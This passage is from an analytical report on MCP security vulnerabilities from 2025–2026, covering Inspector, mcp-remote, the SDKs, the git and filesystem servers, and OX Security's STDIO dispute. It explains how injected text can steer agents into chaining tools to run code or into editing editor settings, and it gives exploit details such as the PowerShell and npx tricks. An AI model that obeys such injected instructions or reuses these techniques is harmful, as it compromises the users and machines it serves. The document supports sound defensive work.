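News coverage credited both Tenable and Oligo, but the dates suggest that Tenable reported the vulnerability first. The timeline in Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution* begins on 6 March 2025, when the company asked Anthropic for a security contact. The two then spent almost three weeks discussing whether Tenable had to use HackerOne, a reporting platform whose policies conflicted with Tenable's. Tenable sent the technical details on 26 March, and Anthropic acknowledged them that day.

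Oligo reported the flaw on 18 April. According to Lumelsky, Anthropic replied that another researcher had reported it on 26 March and that a fix was under way. The 26 March date matches Tenable's timeline, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), a copy of the official advisory, credits only Rémy Marot of Tenable. Lumelsky's opening summary therefore gives Oligo too much credit by presenting its report as having led to the CVE. Oligo does appear to have found the flaw independently, and its post explained the 0.0.0.0 route.

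Anthropic released the fix on 13 June, 79 days after it received Tenable's details. *Agentic Danger* (Regalado, 2025) had described DNS rebinding against MCP servers in general on 22 May, and on 6 June Tenable told Anthropic that material about the Inspector flaw was public. Attackers could therefore read about the flaw for at least a week before users could install a fix.

### mcp-remote: from a login address to a command

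At first, hosts such as Claude Desktop supported only local servers. Glen Maddern's mcp-remote lets them use remote ones. The host starts mcp-remote as if it were a local server, and mcp-remote forwards the messages over HTTP. Cloudflare and Auth0 included it in their setup guides, although it is not an official MCP project.

Many remote servers require the user to log in. To open the login page in a browser, mcp-remote has to find out its address, and it gets this from the server. Or Peles found that the server could return something else. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) traces what happens to the address:

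1. The user adds the attacker's server to the host's configuration, and the host starts mcp-remote.
2. The server rejects the first request and asks for a login.
3. mcp-remote calls the `auth` function in the official TypeScript SDK, which asks the server for its login details. In the `authorization_endpoint` field, where the address of the login page belongs, the server returns a crafted value.
4. The SDK registers the client with the server, converts the value into a URL and adds the usual login parameters. The conversion rejects badly formed addresses, but it does not require one that starts with `http` or `https`.
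5. The SDK passes the result to mcp-remote's own code for opening login pages.
6. That code hands it to `open`, a free library that opens files and web addresses with the computer's default programs.

All this can happen as soon as mcp-remote starts, before the model has called a tool, so the host has no tool call to show the user for approval.

On Windows, `open` builds a PowerShell command with the address in double quotes. The command opens a web address in the browser, but it also runs a program if the address points to one. JFrog's researchers first used it to start the Windows calculator. They could not pass arguments to the program, so an attacker could do little with this method. When they tried a program on another computer, Windows showed a security warning.

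They got further by hiding a command in the address as an expression. PowerShell runs specially marked expressions in double-quoted text before it uses the text. The SDK's conversion still replaced spaces with a code, which broke most commands that had arguments. But the researchers found that an address with an invented prefix in place of `http` could keep its spaces, which gave them full control over the command.

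`open` encoded the command before passing it to PowerShell, but this did not help because PowerShell decodes the command and runs it as usual.

On macOS and Linux, `open` directly runs the operating system's own program for opening addresses, without using a shell, so an expression embedded in the address remains ordinary text. An attacker could still start some programs, but with little control over their arguments. JFrog thought further research might lead to full command execution on these systems too, but demonstrated it only on Windows.

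If the user connects to a legitimate server over unencrypted HTTP, an attacker on the local network can still intercept the traffic and replace the login address. JFrog considered this likely inside companies, where people tend to trust internal servers and connect to them without encryption.

Maddern fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16. OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected and links the fix to a single mcp-remote commit. JFrog also started the calculator from an expression inside an `http` address, so allowing only addresses that start with `http` or `https` would not have fully fixed the flaw. A safe program must also keep the shell from interpreting the address.

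### Severity, downloads and real attacks

Reports usually give the Inspector flaw a CVSS score of 9.4 and the mcp-remote flaw 9.6. The scores differ because they use different versions of CVSS. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) uses version 4 for the Inspector flaw, while the mcp-remote score uses version 3.1. GitLab also rates the Inspector flaw under version 3.1, where it scores 9.6 and has the same value as the mcp-remote flaw on every metric.

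Download figures give only a rough idea of how many people were at risk. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw in mcp-remote exposes AI systems*, users had downloaded mcp-remote more than 437,000 times by the time of the disclosure, but the flaw posed little risk to someone who used it only to reach a trustworthy server over an encrypted connection. An Inspector user was vulnerable only while the tool was running, and only if an attacker could reach the proxy or lure the user to a malicious page. But some projects install their own copy of the Inspector, so a developer who updated the main copy could still have an old one elsewhere.

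Lumelsky found Inspector instances that anyone on the internet could reach, but did not publish how many. CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-49596*, based on reports from the company's network of monitored machines, describes automated attempts to exploit the flaw, with no sign that the attackers chose their targets. The requests used `echo`, a harmless command that prints text, which suggests that many of them were only testing whether a machine was vulnerable. Such scans find public servers but miss laptops behind a firewall, and the attempts alone don't show that anyone broke in.

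Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-49596* lists the flaw as exploited in the wild, citing a catalogue from the security company VulnCheck. But its summary of the exploit code describes MCPJam, a different inspector that uses a different web address for connections. The listing may still be right, but the mix-up makes it weaker evidence of exploitation.

The exploitation field is marked "none" in both GCVE's copy of the CVE record for MCP Inspector (2025) and MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025). The mcp-remote assessment was made 24 minutes after the record was published, so it does not cover later attacks. JFrog showed that the mcp-remote attack worked but did not report any attacks against real users.

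### Where the two faults lay

Neither fix needed a new specification. The transport rules already covered the `Origin` check, local-only listening and authentication, but the Inspector's proxy implemented none of them. Arguably, the rules did not strictly apply, since the proxy is a test tool that sits in front of a server. Even so, the fault was in an official tool, and one release corrected it. A program that starts commands for a web page would have the same problem under any protocol.

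Responsibility for the mcp-remote flaw is more divided. Most of the fault lies with mcp-remote because it put a login address from an untrusted server through PowerShell, which MCP does not require. But the official SDK had received the address first and passed it on without checking what kind of address it was.

The SDK reasonably leaves each application to open login pages itself, because a website and a command-line program have to do it differently. But it could have rejected everything except web addresses, which would have protected many applications at once. The Inspector's redirect flaw strengthens the case for a shared check, because the Inspector also trusted an address supplied by a server. Such a check would not have been enough for mcp-remote. The characters that PowerShell treats as code are valid in a web address and harmless in most programs, so mcp-remote still had to handle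 them safely.

### The same error in the SDKs

The Inspector's fix did not protect the MCP servers that developers build with the SDKs. Many of these also run on a developer's machine without authentication, and a website can reach them through DNS rebinding. The attacker's page then acts as the client and can list the server's tools, call them and read the results. The user's AI application is not involved, so its approval prompts never appear.

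The usual defence is to check the `Host` header, which contains the name of the site the browser requested. After rebinding, the request reaches the local machine, but the header still contains the attacker's domain. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the TypeScript SDK compares this name with a list of permitted names, such as `localhost`, and rejects the request if the name is not listed. This covers a gap in the `Origin` check, because browsers always send `Host` but generally omit `Origin` when a page fetches something from what appears to be its own site.

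The TypeScript SDK had this protection before December 2025, but it was off by default. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) treats that default as a vulnerability. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) and *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) describe the same problem in the Python and Go SDKs, respectively.

Other SDKs had no check. According to GCVE's *GHSA-8JXR-PR72-R468* (2026), the Java SDK did not check the `Origin` header, "in violation of the MCP specification", although servers built with the Spring AI framework were safe because that framework checked the header itself. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42559* (2026) reports a missing `Host` check in the Rust SDK, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-63118* (2026) reports that the Ruby SDK checked neither header. OSV's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026) records the fault in mcp-go, a separate library.

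| Library | Problem | Fixed in version | Date of advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript SDK | Protection off by default | 1.24.0 | 2 December 2025 |
| Python SDK | Protection off by default | 1.23.0 | 2 December 2025 |
| Go SDK | Protection off by default | 1.4.0 | 1 April 2026 |
| Java SDK | No `Origin` check | 1.0.0 | 7 April 2026 |
| Rust SDK | No `Host` check | 1.4.0 | 6 May 2026 |
| Ruby SDK | No `Host` or `Origin` check | 0.23.0 | 30 July 2026 |
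| mcp-go | No `Host` check | 0.56.0 | 27 August 2026 |

The Ruby advisory came more than 13 months after the Inspector's fix. The SDKs are separate programs in different languages, so fixing one does not fix the others. The delay is still hard to excuse, since the Inspector flaw had been widely publicized and the specification already contained the rule.

The Python SDK needed a second fix in July 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59950* (2026) covers the SDK's WebSocket transport, an outdated way of keeping a connection open, which the first fix had missed. This flaw was easier to exploit because browsers let any page open a WebSocket connection to another site and rely on the server to refuse it, so the attacker did not need DNS rebinding.

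Upgrading did not always solve the problem. Version 1.28.1 of the Python SDK added a check to the WebSocket transport but left it off by default, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-59950*. Version 1.24.0 of the TypeScript SDK protects local servers created with the SDK's standard function, but developers who had written their own web server setup still had to add the check themselves.

How much an attacker gains from DNS rebinding depends on the server's tools and credentials. GitLab's *Microsoft Playwright MCP Server vulnerable to DNS Rebinding Attack* reports that this server, which controls a web browser, did not check the `Origin` header before version 0.0.40. Pluto Security's *Vicious Circle* reports that the MCP server for CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software, checked neither the `Origin` nor the `Host` header. A website could use the server to control CircleCI with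 the developer's credential. A second flaw in the same server let an attacker use a specially written file name to run commands on the build machine, where the project's other secrets were available.

In the conference talk *MCPwned*, Leitschuh (2026) described MCP servers' exposure to DNS rebinding as a weakness in the specification. That is hard to reconcile with the specification's rule that servers MUST check the `Origin` header, and with SDK advisories that describe the missing checks as violations.

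However, the specification only recommends authentication, which would stop a hostile page even if the server skipped the other checks. The November 2025 revision tells servers to reject an `Origin` header that is "present and invalid", but not what to do when the header is missing. It also requires servers to support GET requests, for which browsers may omit the header. The July 2026 text requires support only for POST requests, for which browsers normally include it.

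## July 2025 to spring 2026: familiar software bugs in individual servers

Checking the `Origin` and `Host` headers can stop a hostile website from calling a local MCP server, but it does not correct errors in the server's tools. From July 2025, researchers reported three kinds of error in popular servers, all of which web developers have known for decades:

- Path traversal: a program that should stay within one folder accepts a file path that leads outside it.
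- Command injection: a program pastes outside text into a command line, and the computer runs part of that text as a command. In the related argument injection, the text becomes an option that changes what the intended command does.
- Server-side request forgery (SSRF): a program fetches whatever address it receives, including internal addresses that an outsider could not reach directly.

Such errors often do little harm in a tool that only its owner uses, because the owner could read the same file or run the same command without it. But an MCP server gets its file paths, options and addresses from a language model, which may have taken them from a web page or bug report that a stranger wrote. Anyone whose text the agent reads can therefore try to exploit such an error, without an account on the machine or a connection to the server.

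### A folder limit in the filesystem server

Anthropic's filesystem server lets a model list, read and write files in folders that the user names at startup. It should refuse any other path. *EscapeRoute*, by Beber of the security company Cymulate, described two ways to bypass this limit.

The server compared paths as plain text and accepted any path that began with the name of an allowed folder. If the user allowed `/work/notes`, the server also accepted requests for `/work/notes_private`, a separate folder. It should have checked that the matching text ended at a folder boundary. This flaw, CVE-2025-53110, exposed only folders whose names started the same way, but an attacker could exploit it with injected text that prompted one ordinary tool call.

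The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, exposed the whole disk through symlinks, which are file names that point to a file stored elsewhere. The server looked up where a link led and raised an error if the target was outside the allowed folders. But the programmer had written the error handler for files that did not exist yet, and it checked only the folder containing the link. That folder was allowed, so the server accepted the request.

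In Beber's demonstration, an attacker with an ordinary account on a Mac placed a link to a protected system file in a suitably named folder. Claude, running for a user with more privileges, then read the file through the server. Beber also had the server write a launch agent, which is a settings file that makes macOS start a program at login. The Calculator app opened when the user next logged in. The server's tools could not create links, so injected text alone was not enough for this attack.

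During the tests, Claude opened an unlisted folder, then checked the list of allowed folders and remarked that its access might be a "security vulnerability". Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released a fix on 1 July.

### A download command in the Figma server

Framelink's community server for Figma gives coding agents the layout of a design. If a normal web request to Figma failed, the server retried with `curl`, a command-line download program. It inserted the web address into the text of a command and passed that text to a shell, the program that interprets commands.

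Imperva's *Another Critical RCE Discovered in a Popular MCP Server* reported that special characters in the address could end the download command and start another one. The server could have prevented this by running `curl` directly, without a shell, and passing the address as a separate argument.

In HTTP mode, the server accepted connections from the whole local network without a login, so someone on the same public Wi-Fi could send it a crafted address. A website could do the same through DNS rebinding. Neither attack was possible in STDIO mode, but injected text could still lead the model to pass a harmful value.

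Imperva contacted the maintainers about the flaw on 8 July 2025. A public pull request exposed its details on 22 July, but the maintainers did not release a complete fix until 29 September. Attackers could have studied the flaw for more than two months before that release.

### Argument injection in Anthropic's git server

Anthropic's git server lets a model use Git, the program that records the history of a software project. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* described three missing checks:

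- The `git_diff` tool shows changes between versions. It passed the model's argument to Git without checking whether it was the name of a version or an option. One of Git's options writes the result to a chosen file, so a tool for viewing changes could overwrite a file, usually with nothing (CVE-2025-68144).
- A startup setting limited the server to one repository, but the server never compared the model's requests with it (CVE-2025-68145).
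- The `git_init` tool could create a repository in any folder the server could reach (CVE-2025-68143).

With the last two, an attacker could have the model turn the folder containing a user's SSH keys into a repository and read its contents with Git's own tools. This would put the keys in the model's context, but the attacker would need another tool to get them out.

Cyata, a security startup, reported this part on 24 June 2025. The next day, Anthropic marked the report "informative" rather than accepting it. That judgement looks too narrow, because the GitHub leak a month earlier had shown how easily an agent can publish what it has read. On 6 July, Cyata also reported the overwriting flaw and a way to run code. Anthropic reopened the report on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September.

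### How harmless tools combine

To run code, Cyata combined the git server with a tool that writes files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server or the one built into many code editors. It first considered hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at fixed moments. Git runs a hook only if its file is executable, and these tools did not make the files they wrote executable.

Git also has "clean filters", commands that process a file when someone stages it, meaning marks it for the next saved version. The filter's command is in a plain text file inside the repository, and Git passes it to a shell without needing execute permission on any file. The attack went as follows:

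1. Injected text leads the model to call `git_init` in a folder where the agent may write.
2. The model uses the file-writing tool to define a filter, choose which files it applies to and save a script.
3. The model writes a file that matches the filter.
4. The model calls `git_add` to stage that file, and Git runs the script.

Creating a repository, writing text and staging a file are all routine operations, and the filesystem server never has to write outside its allowed folder. But because Git treats some text files as commands, permission to write text could be used to run programs. Cyata said the flaws worked "on any configuration out of the box". That is true of overwriting files, but running code also required the filesystem server.

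Anthropic removed `git_init` in September 2025 because the server was meant only for existing repositories. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), a copy of the official record, the December fix rejects arguments that begin with a dash and checks that the rest refer to real versions. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) describes the other correction, which follows symlinks before comparing the requested path with the permitted repository.

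The combined attack may still work after the update if the filesystem server's allowed folder contains an existing repository, because the model may be able to write a filter there. Cyata advised users to install the update and review which servers they run together. In January 2026 the maintainers fixed another path traversal bug, which let `git_add` stage files from outside the repository, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package*.

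### Microsoft's document converter

Microsoft's MarkItDown server has one tool, `convert_to_markdown`, which fetches a document and turns it into plain text. It accepts any address, including internal websites and local files. On a machine rented from Amazon's cloud, one such address can return the machine's temporary credentials. Normally only the machine itself can reach that address, but the server makes the request from the machine and returns the response. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways for Cloud* credited the security company BlueRock with this finding and noted that the attack depends on the older version of Amazon's credential service.

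Microsoft did not treat this as a vulnerability. In a statement quoted by Petri, it said the scenario posed no significant risk because a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way it was not designed for. It gave a similar answer to OX Security, which had reported on 8 December 2025 that the server could read local files. According to OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft*, Microsoft replied that the server was "working as designed", had only the privileges of the user who started it and by default accepted connections only from the same machine.

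That is a reasonable answer to OX's own scenario, in which a malicious program on the computer requests files from the server, because a program running under the user's account could read those files anyway. OX's term "privilege escalation" fits only if the server has more access than the program, for instance on a shared machine.

But Microsoft's answer does not cover injected text, which can trigger calls without any user deliberately misusing the feature. The model's calls come from the same machine, so limiting connections to that machine does not block them. Users have good reasons to convert local files and internal pages, and blocking all of them would make the converter less useful, so an operator needs a way to list the permitted folders and sites.

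The catalogue treats similar behaviour in other MCP servers as a flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) covers a community converter, mcp-markdownify-server, and says an attacker could exploit it with a crafted prompt. Microsoft also fixed an SSRF flaw, CVE-2026-26118, in its Azure MCP server on 10 March 2026. Blueinfy's *SSRF in Azure MCP Server Tools* (2026) gives it a score of 8.8 and says an attacker with few privileges could use it to gain more. Microsoft's reply about MarkItDown relied on the attacker gaining no privileges, but someone who plants text in a document also gains access if the converter returns a cloud machine's credentials to them.

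### The mcp-atlassian chain

The community server mcp-atlassian connects agents to Jira and Confluence and is separate from Atlassian's own server. In HTTP mode, it accepted connections from the whole network and required no login. Pluto Security combined this with two missing checks:

1. The attacker finds the server on a shared network and opens a session.
2. The attacker adds a header naming their own machine as the Confluence site. The server accepts the address without checking it (CVE-2026-27826).
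3. The attacker calls the tool for uploading attachments and names a private file, such as an SSH key. The server sends the file to the attacker's machine.
4. The attacker calls the tool for downloading attachments and names a script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The server overwrites it with the attacker's file (CVE-2026-27825).
5. The attacker's code runs when the user next opens a terminal.

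This attack needs no language model. An attacker could also exploit the download tool through an injected instruction, but Pluto Security pointed out that this works only if the model follows the instruction. The company wrote in its summary that anyone on the network could run code as root, the account with full control of a machine. That is true only where the server runs as root, which the company said was common in containers.

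*CVE-2026-27826 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, notes that an attacker could also use the address flaw to put their own text into tool results, where a model would read it. The faulty code was in the part of the server that processes headers, so someone who reviewed only the tools would have missed it.

Pluto Security sent detailed reports on 19 February 2026, and the lead maintainer, Hyeonsoo Lee, released version 0.17.0 five days later. That version keeps downloads within a base folder and refuses internal addresses. Bishop Fox explains that a server has to check the address after looking up the domain's IP address, and again after each redirect, because a harmless-looking name can lead to an internal machine.

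The new version did both, but it looked up the domain once to check it and again to connect, so an attacker could use DNS rebinding to switch to an internal address between the two lookups. OSV's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026) describes this flaw, which the project fixed in version 0.22.0. The proof of concept simulated the two lookups and did not attack a running server. The reliable remedy is to connect to the address that passed the check.

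The February path check also covered only downloads. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Atlassian package* lists a separate 2026 flaw in the upload tools. When a caller named a file to upload, a remote server opened that path on its own disk instead of taking the file from the caller's computer, as the caller would expect.

### Versions and severity scores

The table gives the first corrected version of each server and the score usually attached to the flaw.

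| Server | CVE | Missing check | Fixed in version | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | CVE-2025-53110 | Folder boundary | 2025.7.1 | 7.3 |
| Filesystem | CVE-2025-53109 | Target of a symlink | 2025.7.1 | 7.3 |
| Framelink Figma | CVE-2025-53967 | Shell characters in an address | 0.6.3 | 8.0 |
| Git | CVE-2025-68143 | Location of a new repository | 2025.9.25 | 6.5 |
| Git | CVE-2025-68144 | Options in an argument | 2025.12.17 | 6.3 |
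| Git | CVE-2025-68145 | Permitted repository | 2025.12.17 | 6.4 |
| mcp-atlassian | CVE-2026-27825 | Download folder | 0.17.0 | 9.1 |
| mcp-atlassian | CVE-2026-27826 | Address in a header | 0.17.0 | 8.2 |

OSV dates the symlink record (*CVE-2025-53109*, 2025) to 2 July 2025 and the Figma record (*CVE-2025-53967*, 2025) to 8 October. The git records followed on 17 December, and the record for mcp-atlassian's address flaw on 10 March 2026. Some of the discoverers' details differ from these records. Beber gave 0.6.3 as a safe version of the filesystem server under its older numbering, but the record lists 0.6.4. Cyata recommended version 2025.12.18 of the git server, one day later than the record's.

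The filesystem and git scores use CVSS version 4, so they can't be compared with the Figma score, which uses version 3.1. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-68143* gives the `git_init` flaw 8.8 under version 3, which raises its severity from medium to high. Beber announced the symlink flaw with a score of 8.4, but the record lists 7.3. Imperva called the Figma flaw critical, but its score of 8.0 is in the "high" range.

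### One build path at Smithery

Smithery hosts MCP servers for developers, so an error in its own systems could affect every server it hosts. A developer submitted a GitHub repository, and Smithery built it into a container, a package with the program and everything it needs to run. A settings file in the repository specified which folder to copy into the build.

GitGuardian found that Smithery did not check whether this folder was inside the repository. Its researchers specified the folder one level up, which was the home folder of the account that ran the builds. Smithery copied that folder into the researchers' container, and their build instructions sent out a credential from the folder.

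The credential was a token for Smithery's account at fly.io, the cloud company that ran the hosted servers. The build system needed it to store finished containers, but fly.io also used this kind of token to control machines, and this one had permission for both. It gave access to 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers, and let the researchers run commands as root. On one server they recorded incoming traffic and found a client's API key in a request. An attacker could have collected keys from the other servers in the same way.

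GitGuardian reported the flaw to Smithery on 13 June 2025. Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account on 15 October. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

The missing path check was an implementation flaw in Smithery's build system, and the token's excess permissions were a deployment flaw. A token limited to storage would not have let the researchers run commands on the servers, though it might still have exposed the stored containers. Any hosting company could make both mistakes. MCP increased the possible damage because many MCP servers use long-lived API keys.

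### Whether flaws in reference servers count against the protocol

The filesystem and git servers come from the MCP project's own repository. Its contents are labeled "reference implementations" in the CVE records, and the maintainers describe them as demonstrations. The flaws count as bugs in the individual servers because the specification requires servers to validate all inputs, which these servers failed to do, and because the maintainers fixed them without changing the standard.

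The maintainers still bear some responsibility for how people use the examples. Users could install the filesystem server with a few lines of configuration, and they had good reason to rely on its folder limit. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) described the git server as a demonstration of how to give agents safe access to repositories, so its missing checks are more serious than they would be in a hobby project.

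Developers also copy reference code. The security company SOCRadar reported that many development tools use the git server as a blueprint, while Petri said only that other servers may have inherited its flaws. A copied flaw is harder to fix than one in an SDK, because the copy remains unchanged under another name when the original is fixed, and the original's CVE record does not identify it.

The same repository may have other problems. A draft on the website of the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, cites public reports that the repository's server for fetching web pages does not check for internal addresses.

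Input validation does not fully address the risk of combining the git and filesystem servers. Writing a text file in an allowed folder and staging a file in a permitted repository are both valid requests. Each server receives only its own calls, so only the host can recognise the sequence, and the specification only recommends that the host ask the user before sensitive operations.

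## The 2026 dispute over starting local programs

The bugs in the git and filesystem servers were in how those servers handled requests. In 2026 a dispute began over an earlier step, when the client starts a local server by running whatever command the host's settings contain. On 15 April 2026, OX Security, which sells code security software, called this a critical, systemic vulnerability at the core of MCP. Anthropic had already told the company that the behaviour was expected. The Hacker News (2026) named the researchers as Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, Mustafa Naamnih, Nir Zadok and Roni Bar.

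### What the SDK runs

In the Python SDK, a developer describes a local server like this:

```python
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["myapp.py"])
```

The client starts Python with the file `myapp.py`, then exchanges MCP messages with it. The SDK does not limit the command to Python or to MCP servers. OX Security's technical post *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that if the command starts a program that is not an MCP server, the SDK runs it, fails to get an MCP connection and returns an error. By then the program may have done damage. OX Security found the same behaviour in the official SDKs for other languages.

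The late error is hard to avoid because a client cannot determine whether a program supports MCP until the program is running. To prevent harm, a check would have to examine the command before launch.

Someone who sets up a server on their own laptop gains nothing from this behaviour, since they could type the same command into a terminal. The behaviour becomes dangerous when an outsider can choose the command, and OX found many products that allowed this.

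### From the first reports to publication

OX reported the problem to Langflow on 11 January 2026. Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents, and IBM handles its security reports. OX says it tried to reach the maintainers repeatedly until they acknowledged the report on 18 March. OX made more than 30 such disclosures to different projects. The CVE records for two of those projects, Jaaz and Agent Zero, appeared on the day OX disclosed the problem publicly.

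OX also asked Anthropic several times to fix the problem at its source. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, Anthropic declined to change the architecture and did not object when OX said it would publish. By OX's account, Anthropic considers the STDIO model a secure default and holds developers responsible for sanitizing user input. After OX's report, the MCP project changed its security notes but not the code that starts local programs.

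Other makers of shared libraries, including LangChain, FastMCP, Amazon and NVIDIA, also rejected the reports. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups the refusals by reason. Some recipients said their product exists to let users run code. Others said their code only carries messages, so the developers who build on it are responsible for security. A third group said the commands run in a sandbox, away from other users' data. OX agreed that a sandbox protects the data, but replied that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

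### Web applications that accepted a command

Most of the CVEs concern web applications with a settings page for adding MCP servers. If the page accepts an STDIO server, the user enters a command, and the application runs it on its own server instead of on the user's computer.

Langflow gave a session token to anyone who requested one. With that token, an attacker could add an STDIO server and run commands with all of Langflow's privileges. OX found 915 Langflow instances through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to various AI models, required a login. Bisheng did too, but anyone could register an account.

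GPT Researcher was vulnerable even when it ran only on the user's machine. A malicious web page could send it MCP settings through the user's browser, much as a page could reach MCP Inspector's unauthenticated proxy in 2025.

Letta and DocsGPT offered only network connections on their settings pages, but their servers also accepted STDIO. The researchers captured the request that Letta's page sends to test a connection, changed the transport type to STDIO and added a command, which Letta's live server ran. DocsGPT had the same weakness. Both projects have since fixed their hosted services.

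In all, the researchers ran commands on "six official services of real companies with real paying customers", they said in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. This is OX's best evidence because it shows that the mistake had reached services in commercial use. Developers kept making the mistake. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54149*, the enterprise assistant MaxKB also did not consistently check the transport type, so a user could import a tool file containing an STDIO command.

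### Two allowlists that failed

Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, tried to block dangerous commands by accepting only certain ones, such as `python`, `npm` and `npx`. Flowise also removed special characters. But `npx`, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages, has an option that runs any command supplied as text. The researchers used this option to run a forbidden command, which worked because `npx` was allowed.

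Upsonic responded by adding a warning in version 0.72.0 that STDIO servers can execute commands directly on the machine, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-30625*. The warning informs honest developers but does not stop an attacker.

### Settings files in code editors

The AI agent in a code editor can often edit the settings file that lists the user's MCP servers. Injected text can therefore lead it to add a server, and starting that server runs a command. OX demonstrated this in the editor Windsurf:

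1. The user visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate.
2. When Windsurf requests the site, it receives different content, which contains malicious instructions.
3. The agent edits the settings file without showing the user what will change.
4. Windsurf registers the new server and immediately runs its command.

OX called this a zero-click attack, although the victim first has to visit a website and copy a prompt. The term fits only the last two steps, for which Windsurf required no approval.

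Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot required at least one approval before their agents could edit the file, so their makers did not consider this a vulnerability. The only CVE from this part of the research was for Windsurf. OX objected that users may approve an edit without knowing its contents or purpose.

The objection is fair because agreeing to a change in a text file is different from agreeing to run a new program, and the editor uses this particular file to start programs. The editor could show the full command and require approval before the first launch and whenever the command changes. This would also stop a rug pull that replaces the command.

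An attacker can sometimes reach these files without using a model. In July 2026, IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* described a flaw that let a remote user with a Langflow account write MCP settings into the configuration files of code editors on the machine running Langflow. Langflow was supposed to accept such changes only from that machine (CVE-2026-9077).

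### The registry test

OX also submitted a test package to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it. This is good evidence that most of the registries barely vetted submissions, though it does not show how many people would have installed the package.

The test also has little to do with how the SDK starts programs. A malicious package can contain a working MCP server that steals files in the background, so even a client that could limit itself to real MCP servers would still start it. Package indexes for ordinary software have the same problem.

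OX's announcement lists the registries as the fourth of four routes. Its advisory instead lists the hidden STDIO option found in Letta and DocsGPT as the fourth, so the research covered five routes.

### CVE records and fixes

The table in OX's announcement assigns CVE-2026-33224 to both Bisheng and Jaaz, which is a mistake for Jaaz. OX's own advisory and Tenable's copy of the official record, *CVE-2026-30616* (2026), both give Jaaz's number as CVE-2026-30616.

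Bisheng's CVE number is less certain. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33224* (2026) connects that number to Bisheng only through news coverage, and in June Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46955* (2026) listed neither an affected product nor a severity. A scanner that relies on CVE data could therefore miss a vulnerable copy of Bisheng.

| Product | CVE | How an attacker could set the command | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|
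| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Settings, with a login | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Hidden STDIO option | Fixed in 0.16.0 |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 (unconfirmed) | Settings, with open registration | Fixed according to OX, which gives no version |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Allowlist bypass | Warning only, from 0.72.0 |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Allowlist bypass | OX gives no clear fixed version |
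| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Injected text edits the settings | No fix listed |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Settings, or a malicious web page | No fix listed |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Settings | No fix listed |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Settings | No fix listed |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Settings | No fix listed |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Network request | No fix listed |
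| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Settings, with a login | No fix listed |

"No fix listed" mostly reflects OX's status reports, so some of these projects may have released a fix since. The DocsGPT version comes from Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated RCE in DocsGPT MCP STDIO Configuration* (2026). Intruder found no fixed version of LangBot, which OX added in June, at the time of its review. OX lists LangBot versions up to 4.10.0 as affected, but NVD's *CVE-2026-54449* extends the range to 4.10.7. Someone who relied on OX's advisory could update to a version that was still vulnerable.

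OX also rates some flaws more severely than the records do. It calls the Jaaz and LangBot flaws critical, but their scores of 7.3 and 8.8 are in the "high" range. The DocsGPT flaw, however, has the maximum score of 10.

### The headline figures

OX's announcement said the flaw affected more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

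On the page that presents its full report, OX Security describes the download figure as downloads of the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs. This figure doesn't measure how many machines are vulnerable. At the November 2025 rate, the SDKs would pass 150 million downloads in less than two months. A developer who uses an SDK only to write a server never calls the function that starts a server. An application that does call it is exposed only if an outsider can influence the command it runs.

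OX's announcement does not explain how the company arrived at the other two figures. A public MCP server accepts connections over HTTP, so being reachable does not show whether it lets outsiders start STDIO programs. The 7,000 may instead be applications such as Langflow, but OX's technical post gives a separate count only for Langflow, with 915 instances on Shodan.

The documents use the figure of 200,000 differently. The announcement gives it as an upper limit on vulnerable instances, while the Q&A at the end of the same page mentions "200+ open-source projects" and gives no total for instances. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, a short summary for security teams, uses it as a minimum, with more than 200,000 exposed servers. It also lists more than 50 million downloads, although its title gives 150 million. None of these figures is a reliable count of systems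 that an attacker could take over.

In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite describes auditing his own company's MCP server in response to OX's findings. He thought the advisory was worth reading, but that its headline suggested more than the technical finding supported.

### Whose job it is to check the command

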